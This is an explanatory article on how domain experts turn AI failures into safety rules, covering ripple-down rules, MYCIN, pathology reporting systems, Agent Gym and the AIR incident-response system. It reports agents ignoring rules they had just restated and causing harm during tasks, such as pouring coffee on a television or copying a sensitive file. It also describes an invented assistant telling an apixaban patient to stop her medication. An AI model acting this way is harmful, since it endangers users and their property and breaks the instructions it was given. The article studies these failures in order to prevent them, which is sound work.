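# Domain experts as authors of safety rules after AI failures

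## What it means to write a safety rule after a failure

When an AI system gives harmful advice in a specialised field such as medicine or law, a domain expert, meaning a professional in that field, can often state what the system should have done. The engineers who build the system can then turn that judgement into a safety rule, a reusable statement of what the system must or must not do in a described kind of case. A failure here means any output or action that caused harm or that a domain expert judges unacceptable.

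In an invented example, a woman who takes the prescribed blood thinner apixaban asks an AI assistant how to prepare for dental work. The assistant tells her to stop the tablets beforehand to reduce bleeding. A pharmacist later reads the conversation, judges the answer unacceptable and writes a rule: "Do not advise stopping it; refer the user to the prescriber."

Part of the problem is that the bad advice sounds sensible. Blood thinners protect people at high risk of clots, and the American Dental Association's *Oral Anticoagulant and Antiplatelet Medications and Dental Procedures* advises that most patients need not alter their treatment before dental work, though there is less evidence for newer drugs such as apixaban than for older ones. *General advice*, from the Scottish Dental Clinical Effectiveness Programme (SDCEP), rules out interrupting the drugs for patients with metal heart valves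 or coronary stents. For patients who take an anticoagulant and an antiplatelet drug together, SDCEP's *Anticoagulant and antiplatelet combinations* tells dentists to consult the prescribing clinician before any treatment likely to cause bleeding, and the pharmacist's rule refers the user to the same clinician.

Current systems could plausibly make errors of this kind. *Evaluating Internet-Based AI Chatbots as Unregulated Digital Health Resources* tested five public chatbots on questions about dental emergencies, found a mean accuracy of 92.96%, and judged the remaining error rate clinically unacceptable. The example here involves drug advice before routine treatment, so the result is only loosely relevant to it.

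### From the bad answer to a rule in force

Turning an assistant's failed answer into a working safety rule takes seven steps. Someone notices the failure, selects it for review, diagnoses it, writes a rule, checks it, puts it into force, and monitors its effects.

Failures can be harder to notice than they seem. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of ways to couple language models with rules, sorts failures into six kinds. Software can identify five of them, including a reply in the wrong format, a statement without grounding and a failed call. No check can detect the sixth, an answer that is "plausible but wrong", from the reply alone; catching it takes grounding, a second reader or a person. The blood-thinner answer was of this sixth kind, and nothing in its fluent, on-topic text would have triggered an alarm.

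The next step is to choose which conversations to review, because a busy service produces more doubtful ones than any pharmacist can read. Somebody has to rank them, usually by how bad the harm could be and how likely the same mistake is to recur.

Diagnosing a failure means finding out why the assistant gave that answer. The model may have learned outdated advice, or the company's own instructions may have told it to help users reduce bleeding before procedures. In the second case, a new rule would conflict with the old one, and the old one needs changing. Automated systems can be poor at recognising when an existing rule is at fault. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), researchers planted faulty rules in an AI agent and let an automated editor revise the agent after seeing its failures. In 18 cases caused by a planted rule, no diagnosis stated that the rule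 was wrong. One rule led the agent to answer "five" where the correct answer was "5". Of the 12 diagnoses of that fault, six incorrectly stated that the agent had not followed the rule. None of the 12 revisions fixed the fault, and two stated the bad rule more firmly. The sample is small, and a single AI assistant coded the diagnoses.

A safety rule has to specify the required behaviour and the condition that determines which cases the rule covers. The pharmacist's sentence is clear about the behaviour but vague about the condition. It leaves unclear whether the rule covers aspirin, or surgery other than dental surgery. Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Gym*, a Google Cloud framework for correcting AI agents already in use, ask for conditions narrow enough to match only the intended cases and general enough to cover similar future ones. These two demands conflict,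 so somebody who knows the field has to decide which cases the condition should include.

The team then tests the rule on past conversations. The rule should catch the case that prompted it and pass a regression check, which tests whether the assistant still correctly handles the cases it handled correctly before. Once the rule is in force, the team still has to watch for missed cases and false blocks. A missed case is a harmful one that the rules failed to catch, for example because the user wrote "Eliquis", the brand name of apixaban, and the condition listed only generic names. A false block occurs when the rule stops or changes acceptable behaviour. The pharmacist's rule will eventually cause one, because some patients do have to change their drugs. *Dental Management of Patients Undergoing Antithrombotic Therapy*, a Canadian review, includes extractions of more than three teeth and periodontal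 surgery among the procedures that require such a change. If a user's prescriber has already told her to pause the tablets and she wants help following that instruction, sending her back to the prescriber does little to help her.

### The forms a rule can take

The pharmacist's rule is a prose instruction, the form closest to how experts talk. Prose can carry almost any nuance, but a model given an instruction may still not follow it. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this using corrections that users had given to coding agents. Across six models and 29 checks, agents complied 31.6% of the time without seeing the rules and 55.0% of the time with the full list. They complied about as often (54.0%) when shown only the relevant rules. Compliance reached 70.1% when each rule had an explicit scope and the system checked the agent's work against it. Some agents repeated a rule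 in their plan and then broke it. The rules were users' working preferences, such as clearing up temporary files, rather than experts' safety rules. A gap between instruction and compliance seems likely in medicine too, though its size may differ.

A rubric criterion turns the rule into a test of a finished answer. A rubric is a list of these criteria, often weighted, that a person or a model uses to score the answer. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), experts wrote rubrics for tasks in investment banking, law and management consulting. The rubrics averaged about four criteria per task, each short, self-contained and either true or false of the output. Writing self-contained criteria takes practice. *Rubricon* (2026) gives the example of a criterion about "the risk-averse stock", which a grader cannot apply without knowing which stock is meant. The improved version names WEC Energy. The pharmacist's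 "do not advise stopping it" has the same fault, because a grader who hasn't seen the original conversation cannot tell what "it" is. A good criterion lets graders score thousands of answers in the same way, but scoring alone does not stop a bad answer from reaching anyone.

An executable check is software that inspects a draft answer, or an action that an agent proposes, and can block it or ask for a revision. It can enforce a rule but miss the meaning of the text. A program that searches for "stop taking", for example, would also block "do not stop taking your apixaban". In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine developers building such checks generally preferred code for formats, counts and particular phrases, and a model's judgement for vaguer criteria. All of them wanted "no hashtags" in a list of names taken from tweets, but they didn't all mean the same thing. One wanted to leave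 out any name that appeared as "#Nike", while another wanted to keep "Nike" and remove only the symbol. Both received the same code, which searched for the symbol, and it was right for only one of them. Zhou and colleagues therefore reserve code for simple requirements without conditions or exceptions. They use a model as judge for rules that need interpretation, and keep a clear rule as guidance when there is no reliable check for it.

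An exception rule overrides an earlier rule in a narrower set of cases, such as users who already have the prescriber's instructions. It leaves the original rule unchanged where that rule works, but it means that nobody can predict the system's behaviour from a single rule.

### Training or runtime

A safety rule can apply either during training or at runtime, while people are using the system. During training, engineers use the rule to change the model's weights, for instance by rewarding answers that satisfy a rubric. A runtime rule leaves the weights unchanged.

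Training can spread the behaviour to phrasings that nobody listed, but it takes a new training run, and engineers cannot easily find or remove a single rule afterwards. A runtime rule works at once and an expert can read it, but it covers only cases that match its condition and adds a step each time the system runs. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues prefer runtime correction because it is "immediate, editable, and reversible". But they want to move a rule that fires constantly into the agent's permanent logic, because they think it has exposed a defect in the agent. Their software does not yet automate that move.

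A rule's form partly determines where it can be used. Criteria suit training because they produce scores. Executable checks can intervene, so they suit runtime, and prose instructions can be used in either setting.

### Why engineers need someone else

Engineers can see a complaint, a log entry or a sudden rise in refusals, but they often don't know what the right answer would have been. When the right answer is already known, software can write the rule. *RIMRULE* (2026) describes a system that compares an agent's failed run with a known correct run of the same task, finds the faulty step and proposes a short if–then rule. The system keeps the rule only if it improves performance on that task. The blood-thinner conversation has no correct run to compare against until the pharmacist supplies one.

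The best evidence on what experts add comes from Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. They asked five dietitians, five maths teachers, ten lay people and five language models to write criteria for answers to set prompts, first from the prompt alone and again after reading three answers. One answer about weight loss recommended diets that a dietitian considered potentially harmful, so she added the criterion "Should not include paleo diet; should not include carb cycling". The models' new criteria mostly described what the answers already contained. The dietitians' average number of criteria on diet safety rose from 1.2 before reading the answers to 2.0 after, while the models' average fell from 1.2 to 0.2. In one maths exercise, a model's criterion required the answer to set out the next steps, while a teacher's required it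 to stop after the first step until the student had done it.

This evidence is indirect, since the dietitians were judging sample answers in an interview, not investigating a product that had hurt someone. The models date from 2024 or earlier and were given deliberately minimal prompts, so current ones might do better. Still, the study isolates the relevant skill, which is recognizing that a fluent answer is wrong and knowing what should replace it.

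Even when an expert is involved, some of their knowledge may not make it into the fix. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues say that the expert usually explains the problem informally, an engineer interprets the explanation and changes the code or prompt, and the expert then looks at the result. They call this process slow and lossy. Having the expert write or approve the rule itself is meant to shorten the process.

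### Rules, labels and foresight

Experts often give feedback on AI systems by labeling answers good or bad. Labels are quick to give and require no explanation, but they don't specify what the system should do next time. "Bad" is a fair label for the blood-thinner answer, but it is consistent with a rule against advising people to stop the drug, a rule against discussing medicines at all, and a rule that the assistant should ask about heart valves first. Those rules would produce very different assistants. The pharmacist has to choose between them, and a colleague who agrees with the label might choose differently.

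Labelling and rule-writing inform each other. The developers in *Who Validates the Validators?* needed criteria to grade outputs, but had to grade outputs to discover those criteria. While grading, one developer found rules they could not have extracted from the prompt. Another thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before starting.

The main argument for writing rules after failures has limits, because experts can foresee a good deal. The dietitians in the study by Szymanski and colleagues set numerical limits on sugar in breakfast cereals and calculated acceptable calorie deficits before they saw a single answer. Rules written in advance can also prevent the first injury, which rules written afterwards cannot. But advance rules miss mistakes nobody imagined, and a real failure reveals such a mistake along with the wording that led to it.

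Looking at outputs can also lead experts to loosen their standards. Two of the developers began by rejecting any output that contained a name that was not a proper noun. After seeing what the model produced, they wanted to require only that most names be proper nouns. This change is harmless for a list of names, but the same change to a safety rule would lower the standard to match the system's current performance. That is a good reason to keep some rules that experts wrote before they saw any output.

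### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

The main task in building expert systems, programs of the 1970s and 1980s, was turning professional judgement into rules. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) defines them as programs that apply substantial knowledge of a specific area of expertise to solving problems. MYCIN, an early example, captured doctors' expertise in medical diagnosis. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) calls the person who builds such systems a knowledge engineer, and counts acquiring the experts' knowledge among the important technical problems of the work.

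As companies took the programs out of the laboratory, acquiring knowledge from experts was one of the hardest parts. Engineers called it the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. They tried structured interviews, asked experts to think aloud while working, and had them sort cards into groups. When two researchers planned a workshop on the subject in 1986 for about 40 specialists, they received some 120 papers. Bobrow and colleagues warned that year that expectations of the technology had become unrealistic.

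The difficulty came partly from asking experts for a general rule without giving them a specific case, since skilled people often act on knowledge they have never had to put into words. After a failure, an interviewer can ask the narrower question of what the system should have done in that case and what about the case makes that right. Most pharmacists could answer this about the apixaban conversation in a minute or two. Ripple-down rules is a method for building a rule-based system entirely this way, with experts correcting it case by case.

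## Ripple-down rules: experts correcting a rule-based system case by case

### Tracing MYCIN's errors to their rules

In the 1970s Randall Davis wrote TEIRESIAS, a program that helped physicians correct MYCIN without a programmer. A doctor answered MYCIN's questions about a patient with an infection, and MYCIN worked out which bacteria were probably causing it and recommended antibiotics. TEIRESIAS kept a detailed record of the rules MYCIN tried, so an expert who disagreed with a conclusion could trace how MYCIN had reached it.

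Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, prints one such session in full. MYCIN had concluded that a patient's blood infection probably came from *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert replied that *Pseudomonas* was wrong and that two other bacteria were missing. TEIRESIAS displayed the rule behind the *Pseudomonas* conclusion, which applied only when MYCIN did not know the bacteria's broader family. The expert accepted the rule but thought MYCIN should have been able to work out the family. TEIRESIAS then showed him the two rules that might have done so and marked where each had failed. One of them covered only infections caught in hospital. He judged both rules correct, so a rule had to be missing.

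The expert typed in a rule that a blood infection, together with a sample from a normally sterile part of the body, is strong evidence for the family of bacteria in question. TEIRESIAS at first wrongly split each line into two conditions, and he corrected it. The program then flagged that similar rules usually included how the bacteria had entered the body, and he agreed to add that they had come through the gut. It also prompted him for his reason for adding the rule and stored his answer, because MYCIN's experts had sometimes come across old rules that made little sense to them. Finally it reran the consultation, and all three errors were gone. Once MYCIN had identified the family, another of its rules identified the two missing bacteria.

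This was a demonstration rather than a test, because Davis played the expert himself and created the fault by deleting one of MYCIN's existing rules. The session still required a lot of him, since he had to judge three rules and understand how one depended on the others. The final check covered only the patient in that session, so it could not show whether the new rule would introduce errors into MYCIN's conclusions about other patients.

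### How the algorithm works

Ripple-down rules grew out of the difficulty of maintaining an expert system called Garvan ES1. In the 1980s, the Garvan Institute in Sydney used it to add clinical comments to laboratory reports, mainly on thyroid tests, for general practitioners. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) describes it as one of the first four medical expert systems in routine use and reports that the engineers and pathologists who had to keep it up to date found the work frustrating. Each new rule could interact with rules elsewhere in the system.

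Paul Compton and R. Jansen, who proposed the method in 1988, had noticed that the institute's experts would look at a case, make a recommendation and, if asked, point to a few features of the case that supported it. In *Ripple Down Rules*, a short guide to the research, Compton concludes that experts can never explain how they reach a judgement, only justify it in a particular context. If that is right, an expert's rule is trustworthy in cases like the one that prompted it, and a system should record that case along with the rule.

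The rules form a tree. The top rule is a default that always applies, such as "no comment" on a normal laboratory result. Every rule can have a list of exceptions, which the system tests in order. The first exception that fits the case overrides the rule above it, and the system then tests that exception's own exceptions. The last rule that fits supplies the conclusion.

When the conclusion is wrong, the correction goes as follows:

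1. The expert rejects the conclusion and gives the right one.
2. The system finds the rule that produced the wrong conclusion and shows the expert the case that originally prompted that rule. This is the rule's cornerstone case.
3. The expert picks one or more features that are true of the new case and that separate it from the cornerstone case.
4. The system makes those features the condition of a new exception rule, attaches it to the end of the faulty rule's list of exceptions, and stores the new case as its cornerstone case.

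In the purest versions of the method, nobody edits or deletes a rule. Early versions gave the expert a list of every difference between the two cases, but many later ones dropped the list because it grew too long to read.

The method protects earlier conclusions by limiting which cases a new rule can affect. A new rule can change the result only for cases that fit the faulty rule, fit none of its existing exceptions, and fit the new condition. The faulty rule's cornerstone case doesn't fit the new condition, because the expert chose the condition to exclude it. Every other cornerstone case gets its conclusion from a different rule, so it never reaches the new one. All the cornerstone cases therefore keep their conclusions, however many rules the experts add.

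Comparing cases also helps the expert stay consistent. A pharmacist who labels answers good or bad can contradict a label she gave last month without noticing. With ripple-down rules, she has to look at an earlier decision and say what makes the new case different. If she can't find a difference, one of the two decisions is probably wrong.

### The blood-thinner rules as a tree

*Paul Compton's home page* describes systems in which ripple-down rules wrap another program, such as one that detects duplicate invoices. The program's own answer stands unless a rule overrides it. The same arrangement would suit the invented assistant that told a woman to stop her apixaban before dental work. Rule 0, the default, lets the assistant's answer stand. The pharmacist's correction becomes rule 1: if the user takes a blood thinner and asks for medical advice, do not advise stopping it, and refer the user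 to the prescriber. The woman's conversation is its cornerstone case.

Some weeks later, a man who takes apixaban writes that he is coughing up blood and asks whether to take tonight's tablet. Rule 1 applies, so the assistant tells him to wait until he can speak to his prescriber. The pharmacist rejects this answer because the man needs emergency care. The system shows her the dental conversation next to his. The conversations differ in the user's sex, whether dental work is planned, and whether the user is bleeding. She picks the bleeding as the relevant difference and words it as "signs of serious bleeding" so that it also covers symptoms such as vomiting blood.

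The system would have accepted "no dental work planned", which also separates the two cases. That rule would have sent almost everyone on a blood thinner to hospital, including people with a question about hay fever tablets. Comparing the cases ensures that the new rule does not apply to the old cornerstone case, but the system relies entirely on the pharmacist to choose a condition that makes medical sense.

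A third correction deals with the false block described earlier, in which the prescriber had already told the user to pause her tablets. The tree then has four rules.

| Rule | When the system tests it | Condition | What the assistant does | Cornerstone case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always | None | Gives its own answer | None |
| 1 | After rule 0 | User takes a blood thinner and asks for medical advice | Does not advise stopping; refers the user to the prescriber | Woman preparing for dental work |
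| 2 | Only if rule 1 fits | Signs of serious bleeding | Sends the user to emergency care | Man coughing up blood |
| 3 | Only if rule 1 fits and rule 2 does not | Prescriber has already told the user to pause | Helps the user follow the instruction | Woman told to pause before extractions |

The woman with the dental appointment still gets the advice the pharmacist wrote for her. Rule 1 is the last rule that fits her, because she shows no signs of bleeding and has no instructions from her prescriber.

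Suppose that someone who takes no blood thinner coughs up blood. Rule 1 doesn't fit, so the system never tests rule 2, and the assistant gives the answer it would have given without rule 2. The pharmacist knows that coughing up blood can be an emergency for anybody, but she attached that knowledge to rule 1, where the failure occurred. Because each correction applies only where it was added, she has to add nearly the same rule again in another part of the tree to cover this user.

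The order in which cases arrive also matters, because it can make one tree more dangerous than another that contains the same three pieces of advice. If the woman with instructions to pause had turned up before the man who was coughing up blood, the exception for her would come first in the list. A user who had been told to pause and was also bleeding heavily would fit that exception, and the assistant would help him follow his instructions without checking for bleeding. The pharmacist could fix this with a further exception, but only after somebody noticed the failure.

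There is some evidence that order matters less than this example suggests, at least for overall accuracy. In *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, Compton, Preston and colleagues cite simulations in which rules added in random order were at least as compact and accurate as rules that a machine-learning program derived from the data. But the "expert" in such simulations is a program that picks conditions using rules learned from classified cases, so the results don't reflect how human experts tire or change their minds. The simulations also compare average accuracy, and a tree can do well on average while mishandling a rare emergency.

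### When a case needs several conclusions

The tree above can give each user only one piece of advice. This is awkward in medicine, where a laboratory report may call for one comment on the thyroid and another on blood sugar. With the original method, experts have to write a combined conclusion for each combination that comes up.

Multiple-classification ripple-down rules can give a case more than one conclusion. When a rule fits, the system tests all of its exceptions instead of stopping at the first one that fits, and it follows each branch until no further exception fits. The last rule that fits on each branch supplies a conclusion. Experts can also write a stopping rule, an exception that cancels a conclusion without replacing it.

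In this version, the pharmacist could put a rule about serious bleeding at the top of the tree, where it would apply to everybody. She could add a second rule advising users on blood thinners to tell emergency staff which drug they take. The man who is coughing up blood would receive both pieces of advice. Rule 1 also fits him, so he would still get its advice to wait for his prescriber. The pharmacist would need to add a stopping rule under rule 1 to cancel that advice.

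A rule at the top of the tree can affect any case, so checking it takes more work. In the original version, the expert compares the new case with a single cornerstone case. Here, Compton and colleagues explain, the new rule must exclude every stored case whose conclusion it would wrongly change. The system shows the expert one of these cases, she adds a condition that excludes it, and the system looks for another that the rule still fits. Even with thousands of stored cases, experts usually arrived at a precise enough rule after seeing two or three.

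Allowing several conclusions can reduce repetition, though it doesn't always. Richards gives an example with five animals. If the expert first writes rules that name the animal and later decides that the system should also say whether it is a mammal or an amphibian, the original method needs ten rules and the newer one eight. If the expert wants both answers from the start, the original needs five and the newer one six. The newer version can also create repetition, because two rules may give the same wrong conclusion and each then needs an exception. Commercial versions let the expert write the exception once, then copy it to the other places automatically.

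Kang, Preston and Compton, in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, also used simulated experts to evaluate this version. Compton and colleagues report that it produced somewhat better rule bases than the original, even where each case needed only one answer. They think this is probably because it relies more on the expert's knowledge and less on the structure of the tree.

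### Results from pathology laboratories

The first ripple-down system in routine use, from around 1990, was PEIRS, the Pathology Expert Interpretative Reporting System. It added comments to chemical pathology reports, using the original single-conclusion method. In nine months of operation it acquired over 950 rules, or about 24 a week, covering thyroid function, arterial blood gases and some other tests. One staff pathologist did all the maintenance as part of his normal duties and needed no programming skills.

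The pathologist also had to enter duplicate rules in PEIRS when a report needed several comments, which kept the system from covering other common groups of tests. PEIRS eventually grew to 2,000 rules, and Compton still describes it as limited by its single-conclusion design.

The largest published figures come from a commercial successor that allows several conclusions per case. A 2006 paper by Compton and three co-authors covers 29 months at one pathology laboratory, where pathologists again wrote the rules as a small addition to their ordinary work. A set of slides, also titled *Ripple Down Rules*, gives the exact totals. The system interpreted 6,302,456 cases, and the pathologists added 16,558 rules, or roughly one for every 380 cases. They spent 353 hours adding rules, or 77 seconds per rule and about 12 hours a month.

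Seventy-seven seconds is a short time to write a rule that may apply to thousands of later reports. Pathologists can work this fast because they have usually spotted the important feature before they start writing, and only have to select it on the screen. The figure therefore probably leaves out most of the time spent reading reports and noticing errors. The time per rule also didn't seem to grow with the size of the system. Richards reports that a rule took about a minute even in systems that already contained thousands, whereas additions to a conventional rule base take longer as it grows, because someone has to check for conflicts with existing rules.

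The error rate is harder to interpret. The slides list an "Error (?) rate" of 0.2%, with 1.3% beside it in brackets, presumably because the two figures use different bases. A laboratory can count only the errors that somebody catches, so both figures are best treated as lower bounds.

Richards reports that by 2009, 14 laboratories had built about 100 of these systems and processed around 30 million reports. She cites an independent survey that supported the systems' value to general practitioners, and notes that they kept growing after the vendor began charging for each use. This is good evidence that experts can maintain thousands of rules themselves and that laboratories find the results worth paying for. The evidence that the comments are accurate is much weaker, because most of the figures come from the people who developed the method, and none of the figures compares the comments with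 an independent pathologist's verdict.

### Features that the system cannot see

Ripple-down rules need cases described by named features with definite values. Laboratory data are close to ideal because an analyser reports a hormone level as a number. Even so, Garvan ES1 converted these numbers into categories such as "high" and "low" before applying its rules.

Conversations are much less orderly. A user might write "there's red on the tissue every time I cough", and rule 2 can't apply until something translates this into "signs of serious bleeding". If the translation fails, the rule won't apply, however carefully the pharmacist wrote it. Rules for modern AI agents have the same problem.

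Nguyen, Nguyen and Pham (2015), in *Ripple Down Rules for Question Answering*, applied the method to free text in a system that answers questions in Vietnamese about a university. Other software first divides each question into words, labels their parts of speech, and marks noun phrases and expressions such as "how many". The rules then look for patterns in those labels. The system analysed 84.1% of test questions correctly. That is promising for a university directory, but a safety rule that relied on analysis with this error rate could miss many of the cases it was meant to catch.

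### Errors that nobody notices

Every correction in this method begins when an expert notices a wrong conclusion. If no one notices, the tree stays the same and the system repeats the mistake. In the laboratories, a pathologist could review the system's comments before they reached the doctor. With an assistant that chats with the public, usually no expert reviews the replies before users see them.

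Compton and colleagues tried to make the system flag cases that may need an expert's help. For each path through the tree, it records the values of every feature in the cases that experts have accepted. It issues a warning when a new case follows the same path but has a value not recorded there. Their example is an expert system that declares a male patient pregnant after a positive laboratory result, because nobody had entered the fact that only women become pregnant. If all the earlier patients on that path had been women, the value "male" would trigger a warning. The man who was coughing up blood would also have triggered one on reaching rule 1, provided that the system recorded bleeding as a feature and no earlier user on that path had reported any.

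In an early study, researchers rebuilt 600 rules of a medical expert system by hand with these warnings switched on. The system warned about every error it made, but experts had to check about 40% of cases, which would be a heavy load for a service with millions of users. The later, larger study by Compton and colleagues used simulated experts on several datasets, including thyroid tests and chess endgames, and the warnings caught many but not all of the errors.

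This is partly because the method checks each feature separately. Suppose rule 1 has already handled one user with kidney disease and another who takes ibuprofen, and the pharmacist accepted both answers. A user with kidney disease who also takes ibuprofen is at greater risk of bleeding than either of those users, but both values are already on the list, so the system gives no warning.

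## Adding expert rules to a deployed AI system

A company that runs an AI agent often cannot retrain the agent's model, because another firm owns the weights or because a training run costs too much to fix one mistake. It can still add runtime rules around the model. Depending on the system, these rules correct the agent's output, check the results of its actions, or interrupt the model while it is writing. Each rule needs a condition that software can test, and someone has to derive that condition from what the expert said. Agent Gym, the Google Cloud framework, describes this translation in the most detail.

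### From a complaint to a condition

Agent Gym treats the agent as a black box. It uses only the agent's input documents and structured output files, and does not read or change the agent's code. The demonstration agent processes invoices in nine stages and can reject an invoice before running all the checks.

In an invented example, this agent rejects a $400 bill for an emergency pipe repair because it came without a work authorisation form. The company's accountant knows that emergency repairs under $500 don't need the form. She opens the case, sees the agent's decision and the result of each check, and types her objection in a sentence. A language model reads her objection, the case, the existing rules and the rules book, which is a plain-text document on how the agent should handle invoices. It then proposes conditions for a new rule, which might be that the agent rejected the invoice,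 the reason mentions a missing authorisation, and the total is below $500.

Ordinary code then tests the proposal:

1. It checks that the rule has the required format.
2. It applies the conditions to the failed invoice. If they don't match, the language model broadens them.
3. It applies the conditions to a sample of other invoices. If any of those match, the language model adds narrower conditions, such as a vendor's name, a range of amounts or a type of service.

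The cycle can run up to three times. If the rule still matches other invoices after that, the accountant sees it with a warning. She can ask for changes, which go through the same checks, and no rule takes effect until she approves it. Code runs the checks, so the language model can't skip one, as it might if they were only instructions in its prompt.

With ripple-down rules, the expert picked the conditions herself by looking at a cornerstone case. In Agent Gym, the language model picks them and the expert reviews them, so she doesn't have to learn a rule format. Reviewing may also make her less careful, since it is easier to approve a reasonable-looking list than to decide what belongs on it.

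### How the rule changes the output

An approved rule runs after the agent finishes its work. Code tests the rule's conditions with 21 operators, including equality, numerical comparison and text patterns, and the rule triggers only if every condition holds. This step doesn't use a language model, so the same output always triggers the same rules.

The correction can be less predictable than the rule's condition. The simplest kind replaces a field with a known value. If the right value depends on the case, a language model works it out and changes only the fields that the rule names. If the agent stopped too early, a language model continues from that point and produces a complete new output. The accountant's rule needs the last kind, because the agent rejected the bill before checking the tax number or the arithmetic. Even if the rule's condition is exact, the model could make a new mistake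 in those later stages. Agent Gym keeps the original output beside the corrected one and logs which rules applied, so an auditor could at least trace the error.

These conditions suit invoices, which have amounts and vendor names in labelled fields. They suit free conversation as poorly as ripple-down rules do.

For judgements that can't be expressed as fields, Agent Gym has a separate component that uses a language model to compare each case with the rules book. If the model flags a violation, the component runs the check two more times and reports the violation only if all three runs agree. This reduces false alarms but also misses some real violations. If a single run detected a certain violation 80% of the time and the runs were independent, all three would detect it only 51% of the time. Runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the true figure would probably be between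 51% and 80%.

### Who may change which rules

The accountant can approve a correction rule for a particular kind of case, but she can't change the rules book or the agent's own logic. Those changes need administrative approval from several people. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues separate the rights this way to stop anyone from planting a malicious rule or changing company policy without permission. They also suggest that some organisations should require a manager's signature on case-level rules.

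The separation makes sense because the rules book affects how every case is assessed. But a case-level rule with a broad condition can change policy just as much. The conditions proposed for the accountant's rule don't mention emergencies. If she overlooked that and approved them, the company would stop requiring authorisation for any invoice under $500, even though nobody had edited the rules book. The separation relies on the side-effect check to keep case-level rules narrow.

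### What the checks can guarantee

The checks in Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues' loop establish that a rule has a valid format, that it matches the failed case, and which of the sampled cases it also matches. The expert still has to judge whether the correction is right, so their claim that the loop "guarantees rule correctness" before the expert approves anything is too strong.

The side-effect check can also miss a faulty rule if the sample is too small. If a rule wrongly matches one invoice in 100, there is a 61% chance that a sample of 50 invoices will include no wrong matches. With 300 invoices the chance falls to 5%, but a rule that wrongly matches one invoice in 1,000 would still pass 74% of the time. A firm that handles a million invoices a year would then apply the wrong correction to about 1,000 of them.

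A different problem arises when the sample does contain a match. The software counts any other matching invoice as a side effect, even though the agent may have made the same mistake on it. Suppose the agent also wrongly rejected a second plumber's emergency bill, which the accountant's rule should match. The language model might narrow the rule by adding the first plumber's name to its conditions. The rule would then pass every check, including the one meant to prevent false blocks, but the agent would keep rejecting the second plumber's bills. The accountant could catch this if she noticed the name and asked why it was there.

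There is little evidence that the loop works in practice. Google Cloud has published the invoice program with software tests that cover, for example, the operators and how the program detects conflicts between rules. Invoices are the only field in which anyone has tried the loop. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues report no study of experts using the system and no error rates from before and after experts added rules, so it is unclear how often an accountant would approve a bad rule.

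### Repairing harm that has already happened

Agent Gym can correct an invoice decision before anyone acts on it. But an agent that deletes files or sends emails may have already done the damage by the time a rule runs. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026), a system for responding to incidents caused by AI agents, therefore combines detection with repair. Each rule includes the tool that triggers it, a description of the harm in ordinary English, and instructions for the agent to repair it.

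In one AIR example, an agent in a simulated home pours coffee over a switched-on television. Pouring triggers the rule, and the agent checks whether the liquid has landed on an electrical appliance. It then has to turn the appliance off and clean up the spill before AIR ends the original task. Finally, the agent writes a second rule, called a guardrail, which checks its future plans and blocks any that would lead to the same kind of incident.

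An expert could write the description and the repair without programming. However, the agent that caused the incident also decides whether an incident occurred. If it poured the coffee because it didn't recognise the danger, it may not recognise it afterwards either, although the rule does specify what to look for.

Guardrails can also be broader than the incidents behind them. In another example, an agent copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. The rule that detects this refers to sensitive files, but the guardrail blocks any plan to copy files from system directories into users' folders, which would include harmless files.

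Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on three agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5. One wrote and ran code, one did household tasks in a simulation, and one used a web browser. The researchers wrote the rules themselves from the lists of hazards supplied with each set of tasks, so the results are only indirect evidence about domain experts. They also had GPT-5 write a set of rules for comparison.

| Agent | Risky tasks | Incidents | Hand-written rules | Incidents detected | Recurrence prevented | Model-written rules | Incidents detected with model-written rules |
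|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 750 | 567 | 25 | 95.6% | 94.4% | 25 | 84.6% |
| Household | 250 | 143 | 31 | 100% | 96.5% | 20 | 96.0% |
| Browser | 210 | 47 | 24 | 93.6% | 91.5% | 25 | 88.6% |

The percentages are shares of incidents, and the number of incidents differed slightly when the agents ran with model-written rules. Many tasks caused no incident because the agent refused them or couldn't complete them.

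Twenty-five rules covered 750 coding tasks largely because the tasks within each category resembled one another. The household tasks varied more and needed between two and five rules per category. A hospital or law firm would probably see more variety than either test set and so need more rules for the same coverage.

Some of the labels are also doubtful. The researchers counted 30 incidents in the category of code with a missing default case, and AIR detected 19 of them. They say the figure is low because the agent's code often didn't contain the bug, but then those runs shouldn't have counted as incidents.

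The most important result for experts is that the agents often needed repair instructions to fix a problem, even after it had been detected. When the researchers removed the instructions and the agents had to work out their own responses, successful repairs fell from 92% to 81% for the household agent and from 98% to 77% for the browser agent.

The guardrails prevented most repeat incidents. The researchers ran 100 household tasks three times, letting the agent add and refine guardrails as it went, and incidents fell from 67 to 5 and then to 2 with eleven guardrails. For 100 coding tasks, incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0 with nine guardrails. Since each round used the same tasks, these results are better evidence of protection against known hazards than against new ones.

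AIR raised no false alarms on 50 safe household tasks, some of them close to the dangerous ones, such as microwaving a potato instead of a fork. That is encouraging, though the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. AIR also raised none on 35 safe browser tasks, but the agent failed 27 of those for other reasons and may never have reached a step that could set off a rule. These counts show how often AIR mistook a safe task for an incident, not how often its guardrails blocked a harmless plan. The checks also made safe tasks take 40% to 44% longer.

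### What went wrong when a language model wrote the rules

GPT-5 wrote its rules from a description of each agent and its tools, three hand-written rules to imitate, and examples of risky tasks. Nobody corrected the results. All three agents were worse at detecting incidents with these rules than with the hand-written ones. The household agent also repaired 89% of the incidents it detected, compared with 94% using the hand-written rules, and the browser agent repaired 85%, compared with 98%.

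Some conditions were too narrow. One referred to putting a metal fork in a microwave, so it could miss other dangerous objects. Others were too general, such as "microwave may cause a fire hazard", which does little to help an agent distinguish a fork from a potato. Some repairs were impossible, such as "restore deleted file" if no copy exists.

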